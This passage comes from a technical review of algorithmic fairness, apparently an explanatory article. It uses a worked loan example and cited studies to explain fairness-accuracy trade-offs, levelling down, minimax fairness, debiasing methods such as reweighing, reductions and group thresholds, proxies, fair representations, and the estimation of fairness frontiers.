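The theorem proves that such tasks exist but not that they are common. Accuracy collapses completely only if at least one group has nobody on one side of the 50% line, which is less likely when a lender has many informative features. Partial collapse is easier to find. The published version, *On the Impossibility of Non-trivial Accuracy in Presence of Fairness Constraints* (2022), cites Corbett-Davies and Goel's analysis of COMPAS, which showed that forcing false positive rates to be both equal and low makes the tool's decisions almost random for black defendants.

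### The price of equal error rates

Than (2026), in *No-Free-Fairness*, proves a bound that applies to far more tasks. It concerns any cost that is never negative, such as 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one. Let a(h) be the average cost of a rule h over the population, a_b(h) its average in a group b that makes up a share p of the population, and a_r(h) its average among the rest. Than measures disparity by the ratio ε = a_r(h) / a_b(h). Let h* be the rule with the lowest average cost, and suppose that even h* has a positive cost in group b. Than's Theorem 1 is that every rule h satisfies

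a(h) ≥ ε × a_b(h*), if ε ≤ 1

a(h) ≥ ε × (1 − p) × a_b(h*), if ε > 1

The proof has two steps. No rule can have a lower cost in group b than h* does, because otherwise one could use that rule for group b and h* for everyone else, and so beat h* overall. And the overall cost is a weighted average of the two groups' costs:

a(h) = p × a_b(h) + (1 − p) × a_r(h) = a_b(h) × [p + (1 − p) × ε]

The bracket is at least ε when ε ≤ 1, and at least (1 − p) × ε when ε > 1. Replacing a_b(h) with the smaller a_b(h*) gives the theorem. Keeping the bracket unchanged gives a sharper bound that covers both cases.

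If two groups are equal in size and the best possible classifier errs on 20% of people in the harder group and 5% in the easier one, its average error rate is 12.5%. No classifier can err on less than 20% of the harder group, so equalizing the error rates requires raising the easier group's rate to at least 20%, which raises the average to at least 20% as well.

| Easier group's error ÷ harder group's | Than's bound on average error | Lowest average error possible |
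|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (the most accurate rule) | 5% | 12.5% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 15% |
| 0.8 | 16% | 18% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |

Than describes the theorem as meaning that "any decision rule is either bad or unfair", which goes too far. If the groups are equally hard to predict, the most accurate rule already has equal error rates and there is nothing to trade. Even in the example, a rule that errs 20% of the time may be very useful. Than contrasts the theorem with Pinzón and colleagues' specially constructed tasks, arguing that some irreducible error is present in almost every real problem. That is a fair point about the assumption, but the conclusion is also much weaker. Pinzón and colleagues found tasks on which fairness removes all useful accuracy, whereas Than's bound usually removes some of it. (Than's other theorems concern small samples and restricted models.)

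### Which criteria the bound covers

Than presents demographic parity and equalized odds as special cases, alongside equal error rates, but the theorem is of little use for either. For demographic parity, Than assigns a cost of 1 to each positive decision. A rule that refuses everyone then has zero cost, so h* has zero cost in every group and the theorem's condition fails. Equalized odds has the same problem, because approving everyone has zero cost if only false negatives count, and refusing everyone has zero cost if only false positives count. The bound therefore needs a cost that no constant rule can reduce to zero, such as total error or a weighted sum of both kinds of mistake.

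A second problem is that Than's measure of false negatives depends on the base rate. Than assigns a cost of 1 to each repayer refused and 0 to everyone else, then averages over the whole group. This gives the share of all applicants who are repayers and were refused, not the false negative rate. The loan check refuses 20% of repayers in both groups, so it satisfies equal opportunity, but on Than's measure its cost appears four times as high in group A (16%, or 160 of 1,000 applicants) as in group B (4%, or 40 of 1,000).

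The first step of the proof also requires that the rule can identify members of group B. Suppose the lender has no information about applicants, not even their group membership. Approving everyone and refusing everyone are then each 50% accurate. If h* approves everyone, its error in group B is 80%, while refusing everyone would reduce that error to 20%. So h* is not the best rule for group B, and the proof fails.

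### Levelling down

In the example with error rates of 20% and 5%, parity requires 15 more mistakes for every 100 people in the easier group and helps nobody in the harder group. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down, which means making a better-served group worse off to reduce a disparity when the loss is not needed to help anyone else.

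They illustrate it with an imagined system that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among black patients than among white patients. The developers can move the least certain "low risk" black patients to "high risk", which catches more cancers but also leads to some unnecessary scans. If a gap remains once the extra false alarms become unacceptable, the developers can close it only by moving some white patients from high risk to low risk. The system then misses more cancers among white patients, and no black patient benefits.

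Standard methods tend to produce this result because they require equal rates across groups without specifying what the rate should be. Equal opportunity is satisfied whether the system finds 70% of cancers in both groups or 90%. Developers usually choose the most accurate model that meets the criterion. The changes that reduce accuracy least are to borderline cases, which are switched to positive in the worse-served group and to negative in the better-served group. Raising the worse-served group to the other group's original level would mean changing decisions further from the threshold, which reduces accuracy more.

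Mittelstadt and colleagues tested this with Fairlearn, a widely used fairness toolkit. They ran its introductory example on census data three times, equalizing in turn the rates of positive decisions, true positives and true negatives between men and women. Each time, the worse-served group improved and the better-served group got worse. A method from IBM's AI Fairness 360 toolkit produced the same pattern. These tests alone do not prove levelling down, which requires that the worse-served group could have improved without the other group's loss. Such losses are easy to miss because researchers usually report only the gap between groups. In computer vision, Zietlow and colleagues found that most of the methods they examined narrowed the gap in true positive rates but lowered the average rate in every group.

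Strict egalitarians defend levelling down because they value equality in itself, and Kuppler and colleagues, whom the paper cites, hold that nobody could adequately justify an unequal distribution of prediction errors. Philosophers usually object that an outcome can hardly be better if it is better for nobody. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling down can sometimes serve a further purpose. A college may have to cut lavish funding for men's sport to reach a level it can afford for women too. Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing all marriage licences while the law on same-sex couples was in dispute, which put pressure on the state. Similarly, a developer might temporarily degrade a model to block its release until it works for everyone.

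These arguments apply poorly to diagnosis, because detecting one patient's cancer does not use up the chance to detect another's. Lending is less clear-cut. If the lender can fund only 1,000 loans, refusing someone in group A may free money for someone in group B who would repay, which is redistribution rather than levelling down. But a fairness constraint on error rates does not account for the budget, so someone has to establish separately whether the loss helps anyone.

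### Protecting the worst-off group instead

Minimax fairness replaces equality with a different goal, which is to make the highest error rate of any group as low as possible:

minimize over h: the largest of error₁(h), error₂(h), …, error_K(h)

Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020) show in *Minimax Group Fairness* that no group can do worse when a model minimizes the highest group error rate than when it equalizes error rates across groups. If some model gives every group an error rate of g, the minimax model's highest group error rate is at most g.

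In the example above, the minimax value is 20%, and the easier group's error can be anywhere from 5% to 20% without changing it. The goal therefore needs a tie-break. Diana and colleagues propose choosing the model with the lowest overall error among those that keep every group's error below a cap. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) instead minimizes the highest group error, then the second highest, and so on. Both approaches give the easier group an error of 5%.

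When a flexible model can identify the groups, the Bayes-optimal classifier is already minimax, because it minimizes each group's error separately. Aiming to minimize the highest group error rate makes a difference when one rule has to serve groups that call for different decisions. A lender with no information about applicants would err on 80% of group B by approving everyone, and on 80% of group A by refusing everyone. The minimax rule approves each applicant with probability 1/2, which errs on 50% of each group. Equalizing the groups' error rates leads to the same rule in this case.

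Diana and colleagues compared the two goals on the COMPAS data, using the same type of model for both and defining groups by race and by sex. Under the minimax model, the worst group had an error of about 32.5% and the best about 29.5%. The equal-error model had errors of 38% to 39% in all groups, so every group did worse than under the minimax model, including those that started with the highest error. The researchers measured these errors on the training data, so the figures are better evidence of how the two goals compare than of how the models would perform on new defendants. In a forecast of bicycle rentals in Seoul, with the seasons as groups, equalizing errors raised the error for autumn and winter and did not lower it for spring or summer.

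How well minimax fairness works still depends on which error it minimizes. For the lender who knows only group membership, the minimax rule is to approve all of A and none of B, which denies loans to everyone in B who would repay. Minimizing the worst false negative rate instead means approving everyone, which brings that rate to zero.

Diana and colleagues avoid such trivial solutions by capping one kind of error and minimizing total error under the cap. On the COMPAS data, the most accurate model had a false positive rate of about 37% in its worst group. Capping the rate at 5% for every group gave a total error of 39%, and lowering the cap to zero gave 44%. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose a similar approach, minimum rate constraints, which set a minimum for every group on a rate such as the share of cancers found and let groups differ above it.

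Requiring a floor instead of exact equality does not remove the limits of the task. If the lender without the check must approve at least 80% of repayers in each group, its most accurate option is to approve everyone in A and a random 80% of B. This gives 56% accuracy, slightly better than the 50% that exact equality allows. With the check, the lender can meet the same floor at 80% accuracy.

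## How debiasing methods work and where they use the sensitive attribute

The lender in these examples knows the whole population and can pick a rule by hand, but a developer usually has only past records and a learning program. Debiasing methods help by changing the training data, the training itself or the finished model's decisions, and they differ in when they need the sensitive attribute. *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (Lin and Booth, 2026) sorts the research into the same three classes and notes that most of these methods rely on access to the attribute.

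### Before training: reweighing

Kamiran and Calders surveyed several ways to repair training data, such as dropping the sensitive attribute or changing some of the labels. Reweighing leaves the labels alone. It makes some records count for more than others, so that group and outcome are unrelated in the weighted data. The weight for a person in group a with outcome y is

w(a, y) = [P(A = a) × P(Y = y)] / P(A = a, Y = y)

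The numerator is the share of such people that we would expect if group and outcome were independent, and the denominator is their actual share. As *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) explains, combinations that are rarer than expected get a weight above 1, and combinations that are more common than expected get a weight below 1. The 2,000 applicants, treated as past cases, get these weights:

| Past applicants | Actual number | Expected number | Weight | Weighted number |
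|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, repaid | 800 | 500 | 0.625 | 500 |
| Group A, defaulted | 200 | 500 | 2.5 | 500 |
| Group B, repaid | 200 | 500 | 2.5 | 500 |
| Group B, defaulted | 800 | 500 | 0.625 | 500 |

The learning program then counts a mistake about a repayer in group B four times as heavily as a mistake about a repayer in group A. If the program cannot handle weights, the developer can draw a new training set in which each record's chance of selection is proportional to its weight. *Through the Data Management Lens* (2021) describes the method in this form.

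In the weighted data, half of each group repays, so group membership alone does not predict repayment. The check still does, because in both groups 80% of those who passed it repay, compared with 20% of those who failed it. A model trained on these data therefore follows the check. Without the weights, the model could approve everyone in group A and no one in group B and be just as accurate as if it followed the check.

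A model that follows the check approves 68% of group A and 32% of group B. Reweighing targets demographic parity, according to *Through the Data Management Lens*, but here it leaves a gap of 36 percentage points. The gap remains because reweighing makes group and label independent only in the training data, and real applicants in group A still pass the check more often. Like the check, the model satisfies equalized odds.

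*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) found something similar on real data, where reweighing often left a substantial disparity in approval rates. The paper also notes that reweighing's weights are among those its own method can use for equalized odds. *FairBalance* (2021) aims at equalized odds directly, with weights that make the two outcomes equally common within each group. In the loan example, these weights are twice those in the table because half of all applicants repay.

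Reweighing requires the group and outcome of every training record. The finished model needs an applicant's group only if the developer included it as a feature.

### During training: a game over prices

Agarwal and colleagues turn fair classification into a series of ordinary learning problems. In each one, every training record carries a cost for approving that person and a cost for refusing them, and the learning program looks for the rule with the lowest total cost. The costs come from a game between two players, which *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026), an extension to tasks with more than two outcomes, calls a learner and an auditor. The learner chooses a rule h. The auditor sets a price λ on each way of violating the criterion. The learner pays

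L(h, λ) = error(h) + the sum over all constraints k of λ_k × [violation_k(h) − tolerance_k]

The prices cannot be negative, and their total has a cap. The game runs as follows:

1. The auditor starts with equal prices.
2. The learner converts the prices into costs for each record and trains a rule on them.
3. The auditor measures the rule's disparities and raises the price of any violation that exceeds the tolerance.
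4. The two repeat these steps until neither could gain more than a small amount by changing its average choice.

The result is a mixture of all the rules trained along the way. For each applicant, the lender draws one rule at random from the mixture and applies it.

With demographic parity and two groups of equal size, the prices reduce to a single number, δ. This is a surcharge on each approval in group A and an equal discount on each approval in group B. At δ = 0.5 the costs are:

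| Training record | Cost of refusing | Cost of approving |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, repaid | 1 | 0.5 |
| Group A, defaulted | 0 | 1.5 |
| Group B, repaid | 1 | −0.5 |
| Group B, defaulted | 0 | 0.5 |

With this penalty, a learner that sees both the check and the group follows the check, which leaves the gap of 36 points, so the auditor raises the penalty. Once δ passes 0.88, the learner switches to refusing everyone in A, including those who passed, and approving everyone in B, including those who failed. That creates a gap of 100 points in the other direction, and the auditor lowers the penalty again. The game settles on a mixture that follows the check about 74% of the time and refuses all of A and approves all of B the other 26%. This mixture approves half of each group and is 64% accurate, compared with 80% for the check alone.

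Developers may not want to decide loans by drawing rules at random. Agarwal and colleagues suggest instead training one model at each of many fixed penalty weights and choosing the best compromise. This often works well, but it fails in the loan example, where the gap jumps from 36 points in one direction to 100 in the other as the weight changes.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that the mixture is nearly as accurate as the best fair mixture of models of the chosen type. For most types of model, the shortfall in accuracy shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of records. The guarantee on a group's disparity is weaker when there are fewer records from that group. The method covers demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds. It cannot enforce predictive parity or calibration, because these criteria compare people who received the same prediction,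 and who those people are depends on the model.

The reductions method also needs everyone's group in the training data, but the finished model can make predictions without it. Leaving it out can reduce accuracy. A lender that sees only the check can approve some share of those who passed and some share of those who failed. Because 68% of group A passed and only 32% of group B did, the groups' approval rates can match only if the two shares are equal. Approval then doesn't depend on the check, and accuracy is 50%. Agarwal and colleagues gave every method the attribute as a feature, to make the comparison with post-processing fair, so their experiments do not measure this loss.

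### After training: separate thresholds and lotteries

Hardt and colleagues' correction leaves the trained model unchanged but changes how the lender uses its output. For a yes-or-no model and two groups, the correction consists of four probabilities, the chances of approval after a yes and after a no in each group. *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) describes the correction as randomly flipping some of the original predictions.

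To reach demographic parity, the lender can randomly refuse 360 of the 680 group A applicants who passed the check, leaving 320 approvals in each group. About 339 of the 360 would have repaid and 21 would have defaulted, so the lender makes 318 fewer correct decisions and accuracy falls from 80% to 64%. This is the same accuracy as in the game, and no rule based on the check and group membership can do better under exact parity.

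For equalized odds, suppose the check were right about only 70% of both repayers and defaulters in group B, and still 80% in group A. The lender could then equalize both error rates by approving five-sixths of those who passed in group A and one-sixth of those who failed. This would lower group A's accuracy to 70% and change nothing for group B. If the lender wanted only equal opportunity, it could refuse one in eight of those who passed in group A, and overall accuracy would fall from 75% to 71%, compared with 70% under equalized odds.

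A score gives the lender more options than a yes-or-no check. Each threshold produces a true positive rate and a false positive rate, and plotting these pairs for one group gives its ROC curve. The lender can reach any point on the straight line between two points on the curve by choosing at random between their thresholds. Equalized odds requires a point that every group can reach, so the group whose outcomes the score predicts worst limits which points are available. In practice, the lender uses two thresholds per group, approving everyone above the upper one, refusing everyone below the lower one and deciding at random in between. Equal opportunity needs only one threshold per group if the score is fine-grained enough.

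Hardt and colleagues tried this on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, covering four racial groups. They imagined a lender that makes money on anyone with at least an 82% chance of avoiding default, and compared each rule's profit with the most the lender could earn by setting the most profitable threshold for each group.

| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
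| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

With one threshold for everyone, black applicants who would not default were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian ones. Equalized odds costs the lender more than equal opportunity because the scores were more accurate for white applicants, and the lender could no longer use that extra accuracy. The exact percentages depend on a broad definition of default, which counted a payment 90 days overdue on any account. The default rate on new loans was far lower.

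*Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) points out that when the lotteries use different odds for each group, people in one group can't get the odds that the lender offers the other. In the example with the less accurate check, someone in group A who fails still has a one-in-six chance of a loan, while someone in group B who fails has none. An individual could reasonably object that their chances depend on their group, even though both groups have the same error rates.

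Hardt and colleagues prove that if the score is the best possible estimate of each person's chance of repaying, this correction gives the best possible classifier under equalized odds. If the score is close to the best estimate, the classifier is close to optimal. This guarantee does not extend to poor scores. Agarwal and colleagues found that the correction removed disparities almost entirely but sometimes made more errors than their own method.

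The developer can train the original model without the sensitive attribute. To set the thresholds, the developer needs scores, outcomes and group membership for a sample of past cases, but summary counts of these are enough. To apply the thresholds, the lender must know the group of every new applicant.

| Method | To build the classifier | To decide a case | To test the result |
|---|---|---|---|
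| Reweighing | Yes, for every training record | Only if the model uses it as a feature | Yes |
| Reductions | Yes, for every training record | Only if the model uses it as a feature | Yes |
| Group thresholds | Yes, for a sample of past cases | Yes, for every applicant | Yes |

When nobody has recorded the attribute, developers can try to estimate it from other features, as Lin and Booth do.

### Proxies in models that cannot see the group

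Reweighing and reductions suit a developer who is allowed to use the attribute in training but not in decisions. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) argue in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* that such methods often bring the attribute back through proxies, features that carry information about a person's group.

Suppose the lender in the loan example knows each applicant's check result and home language, but not their group. In group A, 90% speak the first of two languages, and in group B, 90% speak the second. Within each group, language is unrelated to both repayment and the check result. The most accurate rule that approves both groups at the same rate approves everyone who passed the check and speaks the second language, along with 38% of those who passed and speak the first. This rule is 63% accurate, compared with 50% for the best equal-rate rule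 that doesn't use language and 64% for the best one that uses the group itself.

This rule treats members of the same group differently for no good reason. In group A, the lender refuses about 380 of the 612 people who passed the check and speak the first language, but approves all 68 who passed and speak the second. The constraint was supposed to help group B, but the lender refuses about 20 people in that group who passed the check, because they speak the language more common in group A. Half of them would have repaid.

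Lipton and colleagues produced the same effect with simulated hiring records. Employers had hired on work experience alone, and men averaged about 11 years of it, compared with 5 for women. Women also had longer hair. A widely cited method that used gender in training but not when making decisions nearly equalized hiring rates by favouring long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years' experience and hired some long-haired men who would otherwise have been rejected.

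They then used about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme in computer science. Men and women had almost equal admission rates, so the researchers created discrimination by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The other features predicted gender only slightly better than chance. The constrained model rejected 43 applicants whom an unconstrained model admitted, including 5 women whose records resembled men's. It raised women's admission rate from 71.4% to 77.6% of men's, and could go no higher. Separate thresholds for men and women reached 78.3% at the same accuracy, and almost 100% when accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Because the discrimination was artificial, the experiment demonstrates the mechanism but does not measure how often it harms real applicants.

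Group thresholds do better because they approve the people most likely to repay in each group, which is the most accurate choice once the lender has decided how many to approve from each. A rule that infers the group from proxies may reject an applicant in favor of someone in the same group who is less likely to repay, so it can at best match the thresholds' accuracy. If the features identify everyone's group with certainty, a flexible enough model can reproduce the group thresholds without formally using the attribute. This argument assumes that the lender knows each person's chance of repaying, and Lipton and colleagues apply it to gaps in approval rates rather than to equal opportunity.

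Developers also have a perverse incentive to add features that predict group membership, even if they are irrelevant to the outcome, because this can improve such a model's results. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) considers the longer-term effects of the admissions case. A model that reaches parity by favouring applicants to fields with more women, such as human-computer interaction, disadvantages women who apply to male-dominated fields such as machine learning. Over time, this could reinforce the imbalance the developer wanted to correct.

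### Cleaning data once for every use

A fair representation is a transformed version of the data, Z, from which nobody can tell people's groups. A data owner could publish Z and keep the original features private. If removing group information this way worked, developers using Z would not have to think about fairness. Zemel and colleagues, who proposed the idea in 2013, hoped it would "turn any classification algorithm into a fair classifier".

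*Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) proves that no fixed representation can guarantee fairness for every later task. Under demographic parity, approval rates must be equal across groups. But any rule that does not give everyone the same decision must approve some possible applicants in one group and refuse some in the other. If only those people apply, the approval rates are 100% and 0%. So any representation that allows a useful rule also allows one that is badly unfair in some population.

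Lechner and colleagues illustrate the problem with a designer who works from data on 10,000 people in one group and 20,000 in the other, and a bank branch that later receives 80 and 37 applications from them. The change in group sizes alone would not break demographic parity, because the criterion compares rates within groups. Parity fails when the mix of people within each group at the branch differs from the mix in the designer's data, which is likely in practice.

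The result for equalized odds holds even if the population never changes. Suppose the cleaned data allow perfect predictions of both loan repayment and insurance claims. Someone could use the rule that predicts claims to decide on loans. A guarantee that covers every rule therefore requires the claims rule to satisfy equalized odds for repayment, and the repayment rule to satisfy it for claims. Lechner and colleagues show that, for two genuinely different tasks, both conditions can hold only if the groups have equal base rates on each task. This matters most when the data owner cannot trust the user, because an honest user's perfect predictions of repayment would satisfy equalized odds anyway.

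Removing suspicious features one at a time is no more reliable. Lechner and colleagues construct a population of 12 people and a feature unrelated to both group and outcome. Adding this feature to one set of features raises the most accurate classifier's unfairness from 0 to 1/3 on their measure, while adding it to another lowers unfairness from 1/6 to 0.

More limited guarantees remain possible. A designer who knows the population in advance can ensure demographic parity for it, and one who also has the outcome labels for a task can aim at equalized odds on that task. *Fair Representation* (2021) proves guarantees for tasks on which the representation is "discriminative", meaning roughly that it keeps the information needed to predict the outcome. Predictions can still be unfair on other tasks.

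### When removing group information creates new bias

Even for a single known task, hiding the group can make some disparities worse. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues distinguish two goals in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?* (2026). Marginal invariance requires Z to have the same distribution in every group, and leads to demographic parity. Class-conditional invariance requires this only among people with the same outcome, and leads to equalized odds. When base rates differ, marginal invariance, like demographic parity, forces the groups' error rates to add up to at least the difference in base rates.

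Parikh and colleagues tested both goals on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. To widen the differences in base rates, they removed positive cases from one group. In the tabular data, they removed half or three-quarters of the positive cases from the group that had fewer, and in the X-rays, they removed half of the women's positive cases. They trained 1,800 models on the tabular data and 60 on the X-rays, then trained separate programs to try to recover people's groups from Z. The table compares ordinary training with the strongest marginal invariance after half of one group's positive cases were removed. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so a model that guesses at random scores 0.5.

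| Task | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| American incomes | 0.40 → 0.04 | 0.28 → 0.40 | 0.89 → 0.79 |
| Dutch census | 0.30 → 0.01 | 0.05 → 0.31 | 0.90 → 0.71 |
| Communities and crime | 0.43 → 0.05 | 0.20 → 0.28 | 0.85 → 0.67 |
| Taiwanese credit | 0.07 → 0.01 | 0.08 → 0.14 | 0.75 → 0.68 |
| COMPAS | 0.21 → 0.02 | 0.15 → 0.11 | 0.71 → 0.64 |
| X-rays, fluid in the lungs | 0.15 → 0.01 | 0.10 → 0.05 | 0.84 → 0.83 |
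| X-rays, enlarged heart | 0.13 → 0.01 | 0.09 → 0.05 | 0.85 → 0.84 |

Removing group information widened the equalized odds gap on four of the seven tasks and the gap in positive predictive value on all seven. In the Dutch census data, the ordinary model came close to equalized odds, and the removal created a gap of 31 points. On the X-rays, the removal reduced accuracy only a little, but it was also incomplete. The separate programs could still predict a patient's sex with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.64, down from 0.98. Parikh and colleagues suspect that earlier studies found benefits partly because their methods had failed to remove the information they targeted.

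Class-conditional invariance did better, reducing the equalized odds gap in the Dutch data from 0.05 to 0.03 with an AUROC of 0.89. It reduced the gap on every task except communities and crime, where one of the groups had fewer than 80 records for some outcomes. It was also more stable when base rates changed after training. As the researchers widened the difference in base rates in the test data, the demographic parity gap under marginal invariance grew from 0.02 to 0.19, while the equalized odds gap under class-conditional invariance stayed small. This stability depends on people with the same group and outcome staying similar after training, which Lechner and colleagues' proof does not assume.

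Class-conditional invariance has drawbacks too. If women with a disease tend to have more severe cases than men with it, aligning the two groups hides that difference, so the same value of Z stands for different levels of severity in women and men. Class-conditional invariance also tends to conflict with calibration. It requires everyone's group and the outcome labels for a particular task, so a data owner cannot apply it once and hand over data that are safe for any use.

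## How close debiasing comes to the best achievable result

Researchers had published nearly 400 debiasing methods by 2022, and most papers compare a new method with a few older ones. This shows which method performs best, but not how much improvement is still possible. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, estimate the fairness frontier for a task and measure how far below it existing methods fall.

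Aleatoric discrimination is the part of the problem determined by the frontier. It comes from the population, the features and the choice of criterion, so no model can avoid it. Epistemic discrimination is the distance between a particular model and the frontier, and it comes from development decisions, such as using an unsuitable type of model or a weak debiasing method. In the loan example, a lender who sees the check and the group can reach 80% accuracy without a fairness criterion and 64% under demographic parity. If the lender's fair model is only 60% accurate, a better method could recover four points, but the other 16 cannot be recovered under demographic parity on this task.

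The two parts need different remedies. If one group's records have many gaps, collecting data helps more than changing the model. If the type of model fits a group badly, more data about that group will not help.

*Fairness vs Performance* (2026) describes the frontier as a limit on every system that uses the same features, so a lender who obtains better credit records faces a new frontier. The term "aleatoric" is therefore a little misleading, because it suggests something nobody can change.

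### Which confusion matrices a classifier can produce

Wang and colleagues search through group-wise confusion matrices, because nobody can search through every possible classifier, even with perfect knowledge of the population. With two groups and a yes-or-no decision, these matrices consist of eight probabilities, P(Ŷ = ŷ | A = a, Y = y). Accuracy and the rates that demographic parity and equalized odds compare are all weighted sums of these probabilities, so a standard solver can quickly find the most accurate combination that meets a criterion.

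Many combinations correspond to no real classifier. A perfect matrix satisfies equalized odds, but a lender cannot produce it from a check that is wrong 20% of the time. If the features were unrelated to both group and outcome, the lender could only give everyone the same chance of approval.

Wang and colleagues determine which matrices are achievable using a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s. A classifier's decision is derived from the features, so someone who sees only the decision can't do better at any task than someone who makes the best possible use of the features. Blackwell also proved the converse, that if a matrix gives no advantage over the features at any task, some rule based on the features (perhaps a random one) produces exactly that matrix.

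In the inequality below, a task offers several options, and r_i(a, y) is the reward for choosing option i when the person belongs to group a and has outcome y. A matrix is achievable if and only if, for every such task,

Σ_ŷ max_i Σ_{a,y} r_i(a, y) × P(A = a, Y = y) × P(Ŷ = ŷ | A = a, Y = y) ≤ E[ max_i Σ_{a,y} r_i(a, y) × P(A = a, Y = y | X) ]

The left-hand side is the highest average reward for someone who sees only the decision, and the right-hand side is the highest for someone who sees the features.

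Two tasks are enough for the loan example. The first is to guess whether an applicant will repay, with a reward of 1 for a correct guess. Someone who sees the check and the group is right 80% of the time, which rules out the perfect matrix.

The second task uses the reward adjustments from the reductions game. A correct decision again earns 1, but each approval lowers the reward by 0.88 in group A and raises it by 0.88 in group B. The highest average reward achievable using the check and the group is 0.64. Under demographic parity the two adjustments cancel out, so the average reward for following the decisions equals their accuracy, which therefore can't exceed 64%.

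| Conditions imposed | Highest accuracy under equalized odds | Highest accuracy under demographic parity |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness criterion only | 100% | 70% |
| Adding the first task | 80% | 70% |
| Adding the second task | 80% | 64% |

The last row is exact, because the lender can reach both figures.

On real data nobody knows in advance which tasks matter, so the algorithm has to find them:

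1. Find the most accurate matrix that meets the fairness tolerance and all the inequalities collected so far.
2. Search for the task on which this matrix violates Blackwell's inequality by the largest amount.
3. If there is no violation, stop. Otherwise add that inequality to the collection and return to step 1.

Each inequality excludes only matrices that no classifier can produce, so the accuracy found in step 1 is an upper bound on the frontier, provided the estimates of P(A, Y | X) are good. This bound can only fall as the algorithm continues. The accuracy of a real classifier is a lower bound, because it has actually been achieved. If the two bounds are close to each other, both must be close to the frontier.

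### How near the existing methods come

Wang and colleagues ran the algorithm for 20 rounds, with up to six options per task, on four datasets:

| Dataset | Outcome to predict | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, from the American census | Income above $50,000 | Women and men |
| COMPAS | Reoffending | Black and white defendants |
| German Credit | Whether a loan was a good decision | People under and over 25 |
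| High School Longitudinal Study (HSLS) | Mathematics score, in five bands | White, Asian, African American and other pupils |

The comparison with the bound covered five debiasing methods: Agarwal and colleagues' reductions, Hardt and colleagues' correction, a variant of that correction that preserves calibration, LevEqOpp and FairProjection. The last four adjust the output of a finished model. The measure of disparity was the largest equalized odds gap between any two groups.

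When reductions and FairProjection started from a model close to the most accurate one possible, their curves of accuracy against disparity came close to the upper bound on Adult and COMPAS. The best methods stayed close when they started from an ordinary random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. German Credit and HSLS showed the same pattern. Without Blackwell's condition, the bound on Adult and COMPAS would have been almost 100% at every level of disparity, and the same methods would have seemed far from the best achievable result.

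Wang and colleagues conclude that designing further methods for clean data of this kind brings "diminishing returns". This is good evidence that the best methods solve the mathematical problem they were built for. It is weaker evidence of what a developer with only a sample can achieve, because the researchers deliberately removed errors caused by limited data. They trained each model on the entire dataset and drew the test cases from the same records. In *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025) study those errors and show that a shortage of data can affect the groups unequally.

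The frontiers were also calculated for a small set of coarse features. The Adult frontier used six, including sex, age in 12 bands and weekly working hours in 14. More detailed records might allow a higher frontier, and the methods might fall closer to it or further from it. The analysis treats the recorded labels as true, so a model that accurately predicts biased labels can still reach the frontier.

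The choice of datasets is another weakness. Wang and colleagues themselves call Adult, COMPAS and German Credit overused. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a proposal for documenting debiasing methods, cites research that found all three unsuitable for benchmarking such methods.

### When one group's records have more gaps

Wang and colleagues then erased values from the Adult data, removing each feature with a probability of 10%, 50% or 70% for women and 10% for men. They did the same in COMPAS, with the higher probabilities for black defendants. They filled each gap with the feature's most common value, then recomputed the frontier and applied the reductions method again.

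As the gaps in one group's records grew, the estimated frontier fell, and so did the reductions curve. The reductions method could still reduce the disparity, but only with a much larger loss of accuracy, because the model predicted outcomes less accurately for that group and equalized odds required it to do no better for the other.

The loan example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the check is missing at random for some applicants, and the lender knows which ones.

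| Check missing in group A | Check missing in group B | Highest accuracy with no criterion | Highest accuracy under equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 80% | 80% |
| 10% | 10% | 80% | 77% |
| 10% | 50% | 80% | 65% |
| 10% | 70% | 80% | 59% |

A lender who looks only at overall accuracy has no reason to fill in group B's missing checks, because deciding by group alone is already 80% accurate. Under equalized odds, however, those missing checks limit accuracy for every group, and filling them in would raise it from 59% to as much as 80%.

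Filling gaps with the most common value is crude because it makes the filled-in values indistinguishable from real ones. Some of the fall in Wang and colleagues' frontier may therefore come from this choice by the developer rather than from the missing information. The experiment still shows that a debiasing method can't restore information that the records no longer contain.

### Newer estimates of the frontier

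Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, estimate the frontier without using the features at all. They need only each person's group and soft label, which is the probability that the person has the positive outcome. This is enough because the most accurate fair rule is a threshold on that probability for each group. For demographic parity, the thresholds are

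1/2 + λ / (2π_a) in the group with the higher approval rate

1/2 − λ / (2π_b) in the other group

Here π_a and π_b are the groups' shares of the population, and increasing λ narrows the gap in approval rates. In the loan example, both shares are one half, and exact parity requires λ = 0.44. The threshold for group A is then 0.94, the repayment rate of its applicants who pass, and the threshold for group B is 0.06, the repayment rate of its applicants who fail. Many applicants have probabilities exactly at their group's threshold, so the lender has to choose among them at random. The method assumes finely graded probabilities, which avoid such ties.

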